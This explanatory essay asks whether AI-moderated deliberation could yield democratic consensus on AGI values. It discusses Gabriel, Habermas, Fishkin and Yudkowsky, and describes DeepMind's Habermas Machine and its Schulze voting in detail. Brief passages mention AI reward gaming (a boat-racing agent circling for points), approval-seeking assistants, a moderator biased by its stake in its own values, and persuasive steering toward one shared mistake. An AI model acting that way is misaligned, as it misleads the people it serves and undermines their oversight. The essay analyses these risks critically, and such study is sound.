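# Could AI-moderated deliberation produce a democratic consensus on the values that guide an AGI?

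## What problem is AI-moderated deliberation meant to solve?

AI-moderated deliberation is group discussion in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system does some of the work of a human chair, such as calling on speakers, answering factual questions or drafting a text for the group to consider. One proposed use is to find values for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who disagree about how an AGI should behave would discuss the question, the AI moderator would help them look for a position they could all accept, and developers would build the AGI to act on that position.

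People disagree about whether any current system is an AGI. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that no generally accepted test for it exists. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said AGI already exists, while 52.4% said reaching it will take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report.

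### Two questions in value alignment

Value alignment means making an AI system act on chosen values. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, divides the task in two. The technical question is how to give a system values so that it reliably acts on them. Engineers can fail at this even with a simple goal. An AI agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The normative question is which values to give the system, and who has the right to decide.

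Gabriel doubts that engineers can simply solve the technical question first and load whatever values people like afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system learns to maximise a numerical reward, which resembles the utilitarian aim of producing the most happiness overall. Rights are harder to fit into this method because they forbid certain acts however large the total benefit. A group might therefore settle on values that engineers cannot yet build into a system.

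The normative question is easier to see in a single case. Suppose that a man with a serious but treatable heart condition tells the AGI that manages his prescriptions to cancel all of them. Should an AGI ever override a person's choice in order to prevent serious harm to that person? Gabriel lists six things with which a system could align, and they pull apart here:

- Instructions: the system cancels the prescriptions.
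- Intentions: it checks that he really meant all of them, then cancels.
- Revealed preferences, meaning what his behaviour shows: it might notice that he has taken his pills every morning for nine years, and hesitate.
- Informed preferences: it works out what he would want if he knew the risks and reasoned well.
- Interests: it keeps the pills coming, since they are good for him.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, by the standards of an individual or a society.

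He favours the last of these because moral principles can combine respect for a person's directions with limits on what a system may do. But this leaves open which principles to use. The man would get his way under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows people to act as they wish unless they harm others, but not under a principle that ranks life above choice.

Letting the system learn values from records of human behaviour does not remove the choice either. People want things that harm them, some want to hurt others, and deprived people often lower their expectations, so the system would learn all of this from the records. Somebody would also have to decide whose behaviour counts. Gabriel stresses that even a perfect record of people's behaviour does not establish how anyone ought to behave.

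### Why the choice of values is political

One way to choose an AGI's values would be to discover the correct moral theory and program it in. Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory holds the whole truth, since each of the main Western candidates either conflicts with strong moral intuitions in some known case or leaves too much undecided. He argues that even if someone did find the true theory, they probably could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. He draws here on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people go on having contrasting beliefs about how to live. Building an AGI on the theory would then impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology that could amount to domination. Gabriel concludes that the task is to identify principles that are widely held to be fair, and in this sense he considers the problem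 "political not metaphysical".

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) argues for seeing an AI system as the outcome of political processes. She defines a matter as political when it involves people's possibly conflicting goals and intentions, each of which ought to be respected. She criticizes research that treats morality as a kind of knowledge, so that a model with more data would come closer to the right answer. If morality were like that, people would have little reason to deliberate about an AGI's values, because they could look up the answer.

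The argument itself rests on the moral premise that people are free and equal and that nobody may simply impose values on the rest. Someone who is certain that no machine should ever help a person die may see little reason to trade that rule for one that more people find fair, but believers in the opposite rule can be just as certain. A harder objection is that a widely accepted principle can still be wrong. Gabriel grants this, noting that people in the past accepted serious injustices and that we may be making similar errors today. He asks for a process that can cope with widespread moral error but doesn't explain how it would work.

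### Three routes to fair principles

One possible source of values for an AGI is the set of principles that people already share. Rawls calls it an overlapping consensus when people agree on the same principles for different reasons, and Gabriel takes human rights as the leading candidate for AI. Some people defend these rights because they think life is sacred, some see them as a contract between citizen and state, and others value them because they promote welfare. But the rights are hard to turn into guidance. Rights against violence and bodily interference have broad support but mostly rule things out, while rights to goods such as health care would give a system more guidance but have less support. In the prescription case, a right against bodily interference would keep an AGI from arranging treatment by force, but it does not settle whether the AGI may delay the cancellation for a day.

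Written codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. A review of 84 such documents, which Gabriel cites, found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantively over what the principles meant. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and people in Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing them.

Another approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would insist on safety and forbid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and might require AI to benefit the worst-off. In the heart patient's case, each chooser would have to allow for being either the man who is later grateful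 for the interference or the man who meant exactly what he said.

*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that people will disagree about what the veil should hide, such as when the choosers live or which species they belong to. If the veil hides too much, the choosers can no longer say what they want, and if it hides too little, their answers again depend on who they are. The disagreement over values then becomes a disagreement over how to design the veil. The veil also leaves the choice to whoever runs the thought experiment, since no real person is behind it.

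The remaining route is democratic endorsement, which means asking people and letting them decide. But just adding up their separate preferences is unreliable, a problem known since the eighteenth century in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual judgments into collective ones. For example, three equal groups might have to choose among three rules for the AGI: never override, delay and check, or always override when serious harm is likely.

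| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never | Delay | Always |
| B | Delay | Always | Never |
| C | Always | Never | Delay |

Groups A and C prefer "never" to "delay", A and B prefer "delay" to "always", and B and C prefer "always" to "never". Each rule loses to another by two groups to one, so the majority's preferences are circular. The economist Kenneth Arrow and his successors proved more generally that every method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking violates some mild condition for being reasonable.

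Gabriel therefore distinguishes continuous aggregation of preferences from a democratic approach, which uses voting, discussion and civic engagement to settle an AI system's highest-level principles. The democratic approach is attractive because people actively endorse the result, which can give it democratic legitimacy. A decision has this legitimacy when the people bound by it have reason to accept it because of how it was made. Gabriel admits that voting may bring the paradoxes back, and hopes that public discussion can sift the proposals first. AI-moderated deliberation is a proposed way to hold that discussion. In practice it also borrows from the search for overlapping consensus, since participants look for a principle they can each hold for their own reasons.

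Some people think the search for consensus is a mistake. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* treats disagreement about values as deep, lasting and probably healthy, and describes a world of many AGIs, each trained on one person's considered values and dealing with the others only by consent. The prescription case suits this idea unusually well, because the man could tell his own AGI in advance whether it may ever overrule him. It is less clear what should happen to people who never gave an instruction, or who revoke it during a crisis. A world of many AGIs would also need a way to agree on common rules that set the boundaries the AGIs must respect.

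### Deliberation and four kinds of consensus

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear other people's reasons and may change their minds before a decision. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made this exchange central to his account of when a norm is valid. Deliberation differs from a poll, which records the opinions people already hold, and from bargaining, in which people trade concessions whether or not anyone's reasons have persuaded them.

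Writers on the subject often say that deliberation should end in consensus. The word can mean at least four things:

- Unanimity: every participant accepts the same position. All conclude, for example, that an AGI must never override a competent adult.
- Overlapping consensus: the participants endorse one principle on different grounds. A liberal accepts the rule against overriding out of respect for autonomy, a religious participant because each person answers to God for his own life, and a utilitarian because machines will misjudge people's interests too often.
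- Common ground for present purposes: the participants accept a rule as workable for now, though few think it the best one. They let the AGI delay an irreversible act by a day and alert a person of the patient's choosing, and they agree to review the rule in two years.
- Meta-consensus: the participants agree on what they disagree about, or that the procedure was fair, and still give different answers. They might agree that everything turns on whether a person in despair is really choosing for himself.

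A group can have both unanimity and an overlapping consensus if every participant endorses the rule against overriding for a separate reason. An overlapping consensus is likely to last longer than a working compromise, because people who hold a principle on their own grounds have a reason to keep it when circumstances change, whereas people may abandon a compromise if they come to think they can get a better deal. Gabriel wants principles to be stable and also concrete enough to guide a system. Even unanimity does not guarantee that they are concrete enough, since a group could unanimously tell an AGI to "respect human dignity" without settling what it should do about the pills.

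Meta-consensus can help a vote produce a clear winner, although it looks like the poorest result because an AGI cannot act on an agreement to differ. Suppose that discussion leads the three groups in the table to see their dispute as one about how much an AGI should interfere, with "delay" in the middle of the scale. Group C, which wants the most interference, now has a reason to rank "delay" above "never". If it does, "delay" beats each of the other rules by two groups to one and the majority preferences no longer form a circle, even though no group has changed its first choice.

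### What the AI would do

An AI system could take several roles in such a discussion, with very different amounts of power. A timekeeper gives people turns and keeps them on the question. An informant supplies facts, such as how many patients die within a year of stopping a heart drug. A drafter, or AI mediator, reads what the participants have said and writes a group statement, which is meant to express what they agree on. A delegate deliberates on behalf of one person, who need not be present. A judge decides which side is right.

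The proposal would use AI only for timekeeping, informing and drafting, and "AI moderator" means a system that does any of these. Using AI as a judge would defeat the purpose, because people would have to live under a rule they had not endorsed. The objection to imposing values applies to a machine as much as to a philosopher. Dai gives another reason not to use AI as a judge. She argues that AI systems do not meet the conditions for moral responsibility, and a judge of values ought to be answerable for the verdict.

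One extension of the proposal is to have AI delegates deliberate on people's behalf, which is attractive because millions of people cannot sit in one meeting. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* describes a similar arrangement, in which personal assistants learn from an individual's messages, browsing and finances, and increasingly deal with one another. The essay also warns that an assistant that learns only from its user's approval may come to recommend the easy action over the one the user would have preferred after reflection. A delegate with that fault would present the user's first reaction, and the user would not hear other people's reasons, which might have changed it.

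### Today's AI or the AGI itself

There are two versions of the proposal. In one, people use today's AI systems to help them choose values, and developers give those values to a later AGI. In the other, the AGI itself moderates. The distinction depends partly on how AGI is defined. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that language models became general once they mastered language, and Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, who thinks that a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than present ones. On Agüera y Arcas's view, an AGI could already moderate a deliberation. In assessing the evidence, a system's abilities matter more than whether it is called an AGI. Experiments with existing language models are directly relevant to the first version, but the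 claim that a much more capable system would moderate better is a conjecture based on those experiments.

If today's AI moderates the deliberation, participants must choose values for an AGI they have not seen. Gabriel notes that people would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system with a public function in health care or education. A group discussing the heart patient therefore has to guess which kind of system its principles will govern. The group may also build the moral opinions of the 2020s into a system that outlasts them.

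An AGI moderator could reopen the question of which values should guide AGI as the system and its uses changed. It might also do things that no current moderator can. Gabriel allows that advanced AI might detect underlying coherence between ethical systems or help people imagine a world run on different principles, though he advises agnosticism about how much it could do. But an AGI fit to moderate must already be honest with the participants, treat them even-handedly, and leave the decision to them. Someone has to choose those values and get the AGI to act on them before deliberation begins.

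## Why might an AGI moderator succeed where people fail?

Suppose that developers had already built an AGI that was honest, treated people even-handedly and left the decisions to them. The argument for letting it moderate a discussion about values has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When people exchange reasons under good conditions, they move toward agreement.
2. Real discussions fall short of those conditions because of status, lack of time, cost, group size and misunderstanding.
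3. An AGI moderator could remove many of these obstacles.
4. So an AGI moderator would bring groups closer to a consensus worth following.

If all three premises are true, groups with an AGI moderator would come closer to a consensus, but that consensus wouldn't necessarily be worth following.

### Habermas's conditions

Premise 1 would be false if argument could not change people's values at all. Decisionism holds that values are subjective preferences that are not open to reasoned argument, and that leaders can only choose between them or add them up. Habermas opposed this view throughout his career, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*.

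Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, names four conditions that people take for granted whenever they seriously try to convince one another:

- The discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
- All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute.
- They mean what they say.
- They are free from external and internal coercion, so that only the better reasons move them to say yes or no.

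Habermas argues that only impartial reasons can succeed when everyone affected has a turn to speak and nobody lies or applies pressure. Suppose a group of healthy people discusses whether an AGI may delay a heart patient's order to cancel his prescriptions. None of them expects to wait for the AGI's permission, so they may never discuss the burden on patients. If patients take part, the others have to answer them, and without lies or pressure they can answer only with reasons. Habermas concludes that a norm is valid when everyone concerned could accept, without coercion, how its general observance would affect each person's interests and values.

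Critics have called this reasoning circular because a rule that gives everyone an equal say seems to contain the moral equality it is meant to prove. Habermas replies that the conditions are rules for arguing and impose no moral duties outside the argument. This reply may satisfy people who are willing to argue, but a believer who thinks scripture has already settled when a life may end can decline to debate it.

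Habermas also describes what would make a norm valid, not whether a particular group will agree on one. The evidence on whether groups will agree comes largely from James Fishkin, who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. In his deliberative polls, a random sample of people answer a survey, study and discuss an issue, and then answer the survey again. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* says these experiments show that, under the right conditions, people with profound differences listen to one another and become less polarised. In an interview with Moscrop (2025), *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, Fishkin argues that structured deliberation also reduces misinformation and political cynicism, citing cases from Mongolia to South Korea.

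People can become less polarised without reaching consensus, since two camps can move closer together and still want different rules. Deliberative polls are also a weak test of whether people can agree on one position. As Reber (2025) points out in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, they don't let participants draft proposals together.

Habermas wants people to accept a norm because they have convinced one another that it is right, whereas each party to a contract signs it for his own advantage. An overlapping consensus falls between the two. The participants sincerely endorse the principle, but a liberal and a religious believer who support it for separate reasons have not convinced each other that it is right. Habermas criticised Rawls on this point. So anyone who uses Habermas to defend premise 1 and then asks the AGI to look for an overlapping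 consensus is relying on a theory that requires a stronger kind of agreement than the AGI would produce.

### Why real discussions fall short

People have already used public deliberation to choose values for an algorithm. In the early 2000s, critics objected that the American system for allocating donated kidneys might discriminate against the elderly and overlook urgent cases. After many rounds of consultation, patients, doctors and advocates arrived at an algorithm that weighs ten variables, and medical practitioners and patient groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*), and developers of an AGI are unlikely to wait that long.

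Most of the obstacles in premise 2 violate one of Habermas's conditions. Deliberation takes time and money, which excludes people who have little of either, and Tessler and colleagues observe that well-resourced groups can be over-represented. Status and verbal skill make the opportunities to contribute unequal, because a confident speaker can do more with the same five minutes. People who fear disapproval may not say what they mean. Coercion is easiest to see in parliaments. In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2020), Fishkin points out that party whips constrain representatives, who can follow their own conclusions only in free votes or through political courage. Misunderstanding is also an obstacle, though it isn't on Habermas's list, because people can hardly be moved by a reason they have misheard.

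Group size creates a more general problem, which Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. He wants political equality (everyone's voice or vote counts equally), participation by as many people as possible, and deliberation (participants think carefully about the issue). Existing institutions tend to achieve two of these at the expense of the third.

| Institution | What it achieves | What it lacks |
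|---|---|---|
| National referendum | Equality and participation | Deliberation: people can vote without discussing or studying the question |
| Open online forum | Participation and deliberation | Equality: access is uneven and organised interests can dominate |
| Deliberative poll | Equality and deliberation | Participation: only a few hundred people take part |

The goals conflict partly because attention is scarce. One vote among millions hardly affects the result, so a voter has little reason to spend a weekend studying the question. Organisers can give people a reason by putting them in a small group where each person has a real influence, but then nearly everyone else is left out. If they instead let in anyone who wants to come, they get the people with the most time or the most at stake.

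Supporters of AI moderation hope to ease the trilemma by making small-group discussion practical for everyone. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom helped build an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind, point out that a human mediator can combine the opinions of five people but not of 1,000. They suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI mediator would look for common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. An AI system could also promote equality by helping less articulate people state their views, and improve deliberation by answering factual questions.

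They have yet to test this design at such a scale, and combining statements in stages has its own risk. If 100 of the 1,000 residents share an unusual view and one of them sits at each table, every table's statement might leave the view out. The final text would then omit a view that a tenth of the residents hold.

It is also unclear how much of the problem AI would solve. In a reply to the philosopher Cristina Lafont, Fishkin says that his own solution to the trilemma is elaborate and expensive, but that the only obstacle is a lack of collective political will. AI could lower the expense, but it would not make a government or an AI company want to hand over a decision. Reber complains that many AI platforms offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". Users of the Habermas Machine, for example, write to the mediator and never talk to one another. If AI lets a million people take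 part on equal terms but they no longer hear each other's arguments, the organisers have gained participation by giving up some deliberation.

### What an AGI could add

An AGI could in principle talk with every participant for as long as they liked, in any language, and remember everything they said.

An AGI moderator might succeed by restating a view in terms the other side accepts. The physicist Perlmutter (2023), in *Reinventing deliberation*, thinks that AI can already frame a text so that different audiences understand and accept it, and hopes that people will use this ability to mediate between groups. Imagine a woman who wants the AGI to keep the heart patient on his drugs because his life belongs to God. The moderator might tell those who care most about his freedom that a dead man can no longer change his mind. This may persuade them, but it is a different argument from hers, and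 perhaps not one she cares about. The moderator could guard against this by asking her to approve the restatement before anyone else reads it.

Perlmutter himself warns that people could use the same ability to draw others to political extremes, and that a society might reach apparent harmony around a "distorted consensus". Habermas expects participants to take up one another's perspectives and to revise how they describe themselves and others. If an AGI does some of this work for them by restating their views, they may accept the same sentence without understanding why their opponents wanted it.

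An AGI might also find compromises that no one has proposed. In the prescription case, it could notice that people who oppose any delay mainly object to a machine making the decision, while people who want the AGI to intervene mainly fear that nobody will notice a man in crisis. It could then suggest that the AGI tell the patient's doctor at once and that only the doctor may ask for a day's delay. A good human mediator might think of this with six people in the room, but nobody could read enough of 10,000 written submissions to see that the two concerns were compatible.

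The last supposed advantage is that an AGI has no party or career. This distinguishes it from a politician who answers to a party whip, but less clearly from a hired facilitator or a resident chosen by lot. An AGI also probably has a stake in the discussion when the subject is its own values.

Some obstacles would remain, and an AGI could make others worse. Tessler and colleagues note that people may misrepresent their opinions to move the group statement closer to their own view, which breaks the condition of sincerity whether the moderator is a person or an AGI. They also worry about how to check the result. It is already hard to tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions reflects opinions that anybody actually gave. Other AI systems could criticise the draft, but people would then have to judge those systems too. An AGI that solved the problem of group size could therefore leave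 participants less able to tell whether it had represented them fairly.

### Could deliberation and AI improve each other?

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, Turan and colleagues propose that powerful AI systems follow the "will of humanity", meaning every person's final, considered preferences over possible futures. They would record these preferences in a table called a will matrix. Each row stands for a person and each column for a statement that might be true of the future, such as "AI systems never overrule a competent adult". Each entry records how much the person wants the statement to be true.

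An AI system would use the matrix to choose what to do. In slightly simplified form, when it is in situation x it picks the response y that maximises

γ(ψ(w), c(x, y))

Here w is the will matrix, ψ is a rule that combines everyone's preferences into one set, c(x, y) is the predicted consequence of the response, and γ measures how well that consequence fits the combined preferences. If the heart patient asks the system to cancel his prescriptions, it predicts the consequences of obeying, delaying or refusing, and picks the response whose consequences best fit those preferences. Konya and colleagues see an advantage in asking people about outcomes, because people who judge only an AI's actions may misjudge their consequences.

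Konya and colleagues hope for "symbiotic improvement", in which the method of alignment gets better as the AI does. In the weak form, advances in AI make better tools for deliberation possible but don't guarantee them. This had already begun in 2023, when Remesh, the consultation company where Konya works, used GPT-4 within months of its release to write questions and summarise answers. In the strong form, the language model that developers want to align would itself predict consequences, estimate people's missing preferences and judge how well the consequences fit the preferences. A more capable model would do all of this better, and training it on these tasks might make it more capable still. Konya and colleagues knew of no system that worked this way, and they call the idea "rational conjecture" until experiments test it.

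If the loop worked, it would answer the serious worry about premise 3 that today's moderators may be too weak to guide tomorrow's AI. But greater capability helps only with some parts of the formula, such as predicting consequences. It doesn't show which rule ψ should combine people's preferences. Konya and colleagues admit that no rule is obviously correct, and the circular majorities in the prescription case illustrate why. The strong form also has the model judge its own conduct. A model with a subtle bias toward intervening could underestimate how much people mind interference, and so overrate how well its interventions fit their preferences. Konya and colleagues list two further dangers among their open problems. Whoever verifies the will of humanity might misrepresent it, and if that will commands real power, others will have a strong incentive to manipulate what people want.

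A model would also have to predict most of the matrix. If 1,000 people each contribute one statement, the matrix has a million entries. If each person then votes on 20 statements, their votes fill in only 2% of it. Konya and colleagues cite early work suggesting that such predictions may be feasible.

### Predicting agreement without deliberation

One could go further and let a machine predict everything. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes humanity would have if people "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they hope to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

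The AI would model how all of humanity would develop if people learned more and grew up further together, and it would act where their wishes converge. Yudkowsky lists three things that should make it cautious. Spread means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable, muddle means that they contradict one another, and distance means that they would be hard to explain to the person today. A strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it should stop rather than guess when the predictions become too chaotic.

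An AGI moderator and an AI that extrapolates volition might recommend the same rule for the heart patient, but people would take part differently. With a moderator, they hear the arguments and can refuse the result. Extrapolation includes simulating how people would influence one another, but no actual person has to agree. Yudkowsky sees the danger of this when humans do it. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks a superhuman AI needs different precautions, because one that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would not be helping him.

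Habermas's theory gives a reason to prefer moderation to extrapolation, which predicts what people would agree on. Although his test asks what everyone *could* accept, he also insists that nobody can say yes or no on another person's behalf, and that agreement on a norm helps to make it valid. On this view, even a perfect forecast of agreement would not give a norm authority, just as a perfect forecast of an election does not put anyone in office. Extrapolation could, however, take account of billions of people who will never attend a discussion and of arguments that would take years to understand. Konya and colleagues' matrix combines the two approaches, since it uses real votes to predict most of its entries.

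### Values, facts and the authority of agreement

Fred is mistaken about a fact, and he will change his request as soon as someone opens the boxes. Some of the changes of opinion in deliberative experiments may have the same cause. Participants in a deliberative poll receive briefing materials and hear one another's views, so a change in their answers does not show which of these moved them. But someone who knows exactly how many patients regret stopping their drugs can still rank life above choice. To test premise 1 for values, researchers could teach everyone the facts first, measure opinions, and then see whether discussion produces further agreement.

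Habermas himself does not expect deliberation to remove every such disagreement. He says that in a society with many ways of life, an attempt to agree on a shared idea of the good is "doomed to failure". He hopes instead for agreement on norms that are equally in everyone's interest, such as human rights. This claim is much narrower than premise 1, and Gabriel found such principles hard to turn into guidance for an AI. People might agree that an AGI must obey rich and poor patients alike, but still disagree about whether it may keep any of them alive against their will. Experiments could help determine whether groups with opposed values can agree on enough to guide an AGI.

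Even complete agreement would not show that the agreed rule was right. When many people reach the same conclusion independently, their agreement is some evidence for it, because they are unlikely all to have made the same mistake. But if one very persuasive moderator has talked to all of them, it may have led them all to the same mistake, so their agreement may be weaker evidence the better the AGI is at producing it.

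Consenting to a rule can also give people a reason to follow it, even if it is not the best rule. This reason depends on how the moderator obtained the consent, and it applies only to those who gave it. If 10,000 people deliberated about an AGI that billions would use, almost no one living under the rule would have consented to it.

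## How does an AI mediator turn separate opinions into one statement?

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine as a caucus mediator. A caucus mediator hears each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept.

### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose that five people use the machine to discuss whether an AGI may delay a heart patient's order to cancel his prescriptions. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes and has eight steps:

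1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. Opinions in the experiments averaged 65 words and usually gave a position and a reason for it.
2. A generative model, which is a language model that writes drafts, takes in the question and all five opinions and produces many candidate statements. The experiments used 16, and Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example in their 2026 paper.
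3. A personalised reward model takes in one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A social choice rule, which turns many rankings into one winner, combines the five predicted rankings.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners. The members read and rank these, and the same rule picks the group's initial statement from their actual rankings.
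6. Each member writes a private critique of the initial statement.
7. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the initial statement and the critiques. It filters them as before, and the members rank the ones that remain.
8. The members choose between the initial winner and the revised winner.

The designers call steps 3 and 4 a simulated election because its votes are predictions. Members vote only on the drafts that win. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, reports that members normally see four statements. If each of the four has won an election among 16 drafts, the machine has written 64 drafts and members have read four of them. If the simulated election removes a good draft, members cannot choose it, though they can still reject a bad one that wins.

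The explainer also reproduces a session on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement leaned against compulsion and suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout. None of the participants had proposed this, so the machine can do more than summarise. After the critiques, the revised statements changed only minor details. Four of the five participants ended up opposed to fining people who don't vote, and the fifth still disagreed.

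Members can approve of a group statement without agreeing on the answer. Tessler and colleagues note that some may endorse it because it fairly reports a "settled disagreement". A statement about the heart patient might say that most of the group would obey him, that some would wait a day, and that both sides fear leaving a vulnerable man alone with a machine. All five members could rate this statement highly, but they would have reached only a meta-consensus. The AI mediator also doesn't check facts or keep people on the subject. If the members wrongly believe that stopping a heart drug is harmless, their statement may repeat the mistake.

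### How the models learned

Both models started as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The generative model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the reward model has 1.4 billion. The training data came from 2,473 people in the United Kingdom, who discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups. They rated and ranked the machine's drafts, and the designers trained both models on the results. New participants then judged the improved drafts.

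The generative model learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples to imitate. The examples were its own earlier statements that participants had rated highly for quality, whether or not they agreed with them. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe the machine's predecessor in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They explain that they ignored agreement at this stage to keep a variety of positions among the drafts. If every draft took the most popular position, participants would have little to choose between in a later vote.

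The reward model learned from the rankings. If a participant ranked X above Y and Y above Z, the designers recorded three preferences: X over Y, X over Z, and Y over Z. They then trained the model to give each statement a score r for that participant, so that the probability of the participant preferring X to Y is

e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y))

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to infer scores from comparisons. Two statements with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring statement's chance to about 73%. During training, the predecessor system also left out up to two members' opinions when it drafted a statement, without telling the group, and then asked everybody to rate the result. This taught the reward model how people react to statements that leave out their opinions. It also let Bakker and colleagues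 test whether the drafts reflected the group's own opinions or were just agreeable in general. People whose opinions the system had left out rated their agreement about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same.

In one comparison, training on the task mattered more than size. The small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that the designers prompted but did not train for the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so the result does not show how a current model would do. But it is a reason not to assume that a more capable system will automatically be able to predict what a particular person would accept.

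To find out which part of the machine contributed most to people's approval, the designers removed parts and compared the results, a method called ablation. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most, although in the session on compulsory voting, the participants' favourite revised statement came from a version without one. In the machine's predecessor, fine-tuning the generative model had a larger effect than choosing among its drafts. Bakker and colleagues estimated the effects at 0.40 and 0.12 in a regression on participants' agreement. It is hard to say why selection mattered more in the later system, because the two systems differ in their reward models and in how they combine preferences.

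### How the Schulze method picks a winner

The Habermas Machine combines rankings by the Schulze method, both in the simulated elections and in the real ones. Suppose that the five members consider three statements about the heart patient:

- A: the AGI never overrides him.
- B: the AGI waits a day and alerts a person of his choosing.
- C: the AGI always overrides him when serious harm is likely.

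| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. The two members who put C first and the one who put B first all prefer B to A, so B beats A by three votes to two. B also beats C by three votes to two. The method always picks a statement that beats every other, so B wins although only one member ranks it first.

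Instant-runoff voting, which many elections use, would produce a different winner from the same rankings. It eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to the voters' next choices. Here it would eliminate B first, and A would then beat C by three to two. The group would get a rule against any interference instead of a one-day delay.

Sometimes no statement beats every other, as when the majorities form a circle. Suppose nine people rank the same three statements. Four prefer A to B to C, three prefer B to C to A, and two prefer C to A to B. Then A beats B by six to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, where a chain is as strong as the number of votes in its weakest link. The chain from A to C runs through B, and its weakest link has six votes. C's only chain to A is its direct victory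 with five votes, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B by similar reasoning, so A wins. With three statements, the method in effect ignores the narrowest majority. If the three groups are equally large, all the chains are equally strong and the result is a tie.

The designers wanted a voting rule that near-identical drafts could not distort, since a language model that writes 16 drafts will often repeat itself. Suppose three members favour B, which calls for a delay, and two favour A, and the machine has written three slightly different versions of B. If each of the three members prefers a different version, a count of first choices gives each version one vote, and A wins with two. Under the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs, each version of B still beats A by three to two. Social choice theorists call this resistance to near-duplicates independence of clones.

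It prevents duplicates from splitting the vote, but it can only choose among the drafts the machine has written. If all 16 drafts are based on the assumption that the AGI should manage prescriptions, the group cannot elect a statement that it shouldn't. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original machine had no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse or representative, apart from a check for exact duplicates. They suggest that a set of drafts should, on average, reflect the range of opinions in the group, while individual drafts offer different compromises.

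### Why the choice of rule is a moral choice

A ranking shows which statement a person prefers but not how much the person minds losing. The predecessor system tried to take this into account. Its reward model gave each member a score for each draft, and a social welfare function combined the scores into one number for the whole group. Bakker and colleagues used a family of such functions:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

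Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of the n members, and α, which is zero or more, sets how much the function penalises inequality. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian choice. As α grows, low scores count for more. The formula would divide by zero when α is 1, so W is then the nth root of the product of the scores, which is known as the Bernoulli–Nash function. When α is infinite, only the lowest score counts. Bakker and colleagues call this version Rawlsian, after Rawls's argument that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

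Suppose five members score two statements, S1 and S2, from 1 to 7. S1 requires an AGI always to obey a patient at once. Four members love it, but the fifth, whose brother stopped taking his pills and died, finds it intolerable. S2 allows a short delay, and all five find it fairly good.

| Statement | Scores | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 29 | 2,401 | 1 |
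| S2 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 3,125 | 5 |

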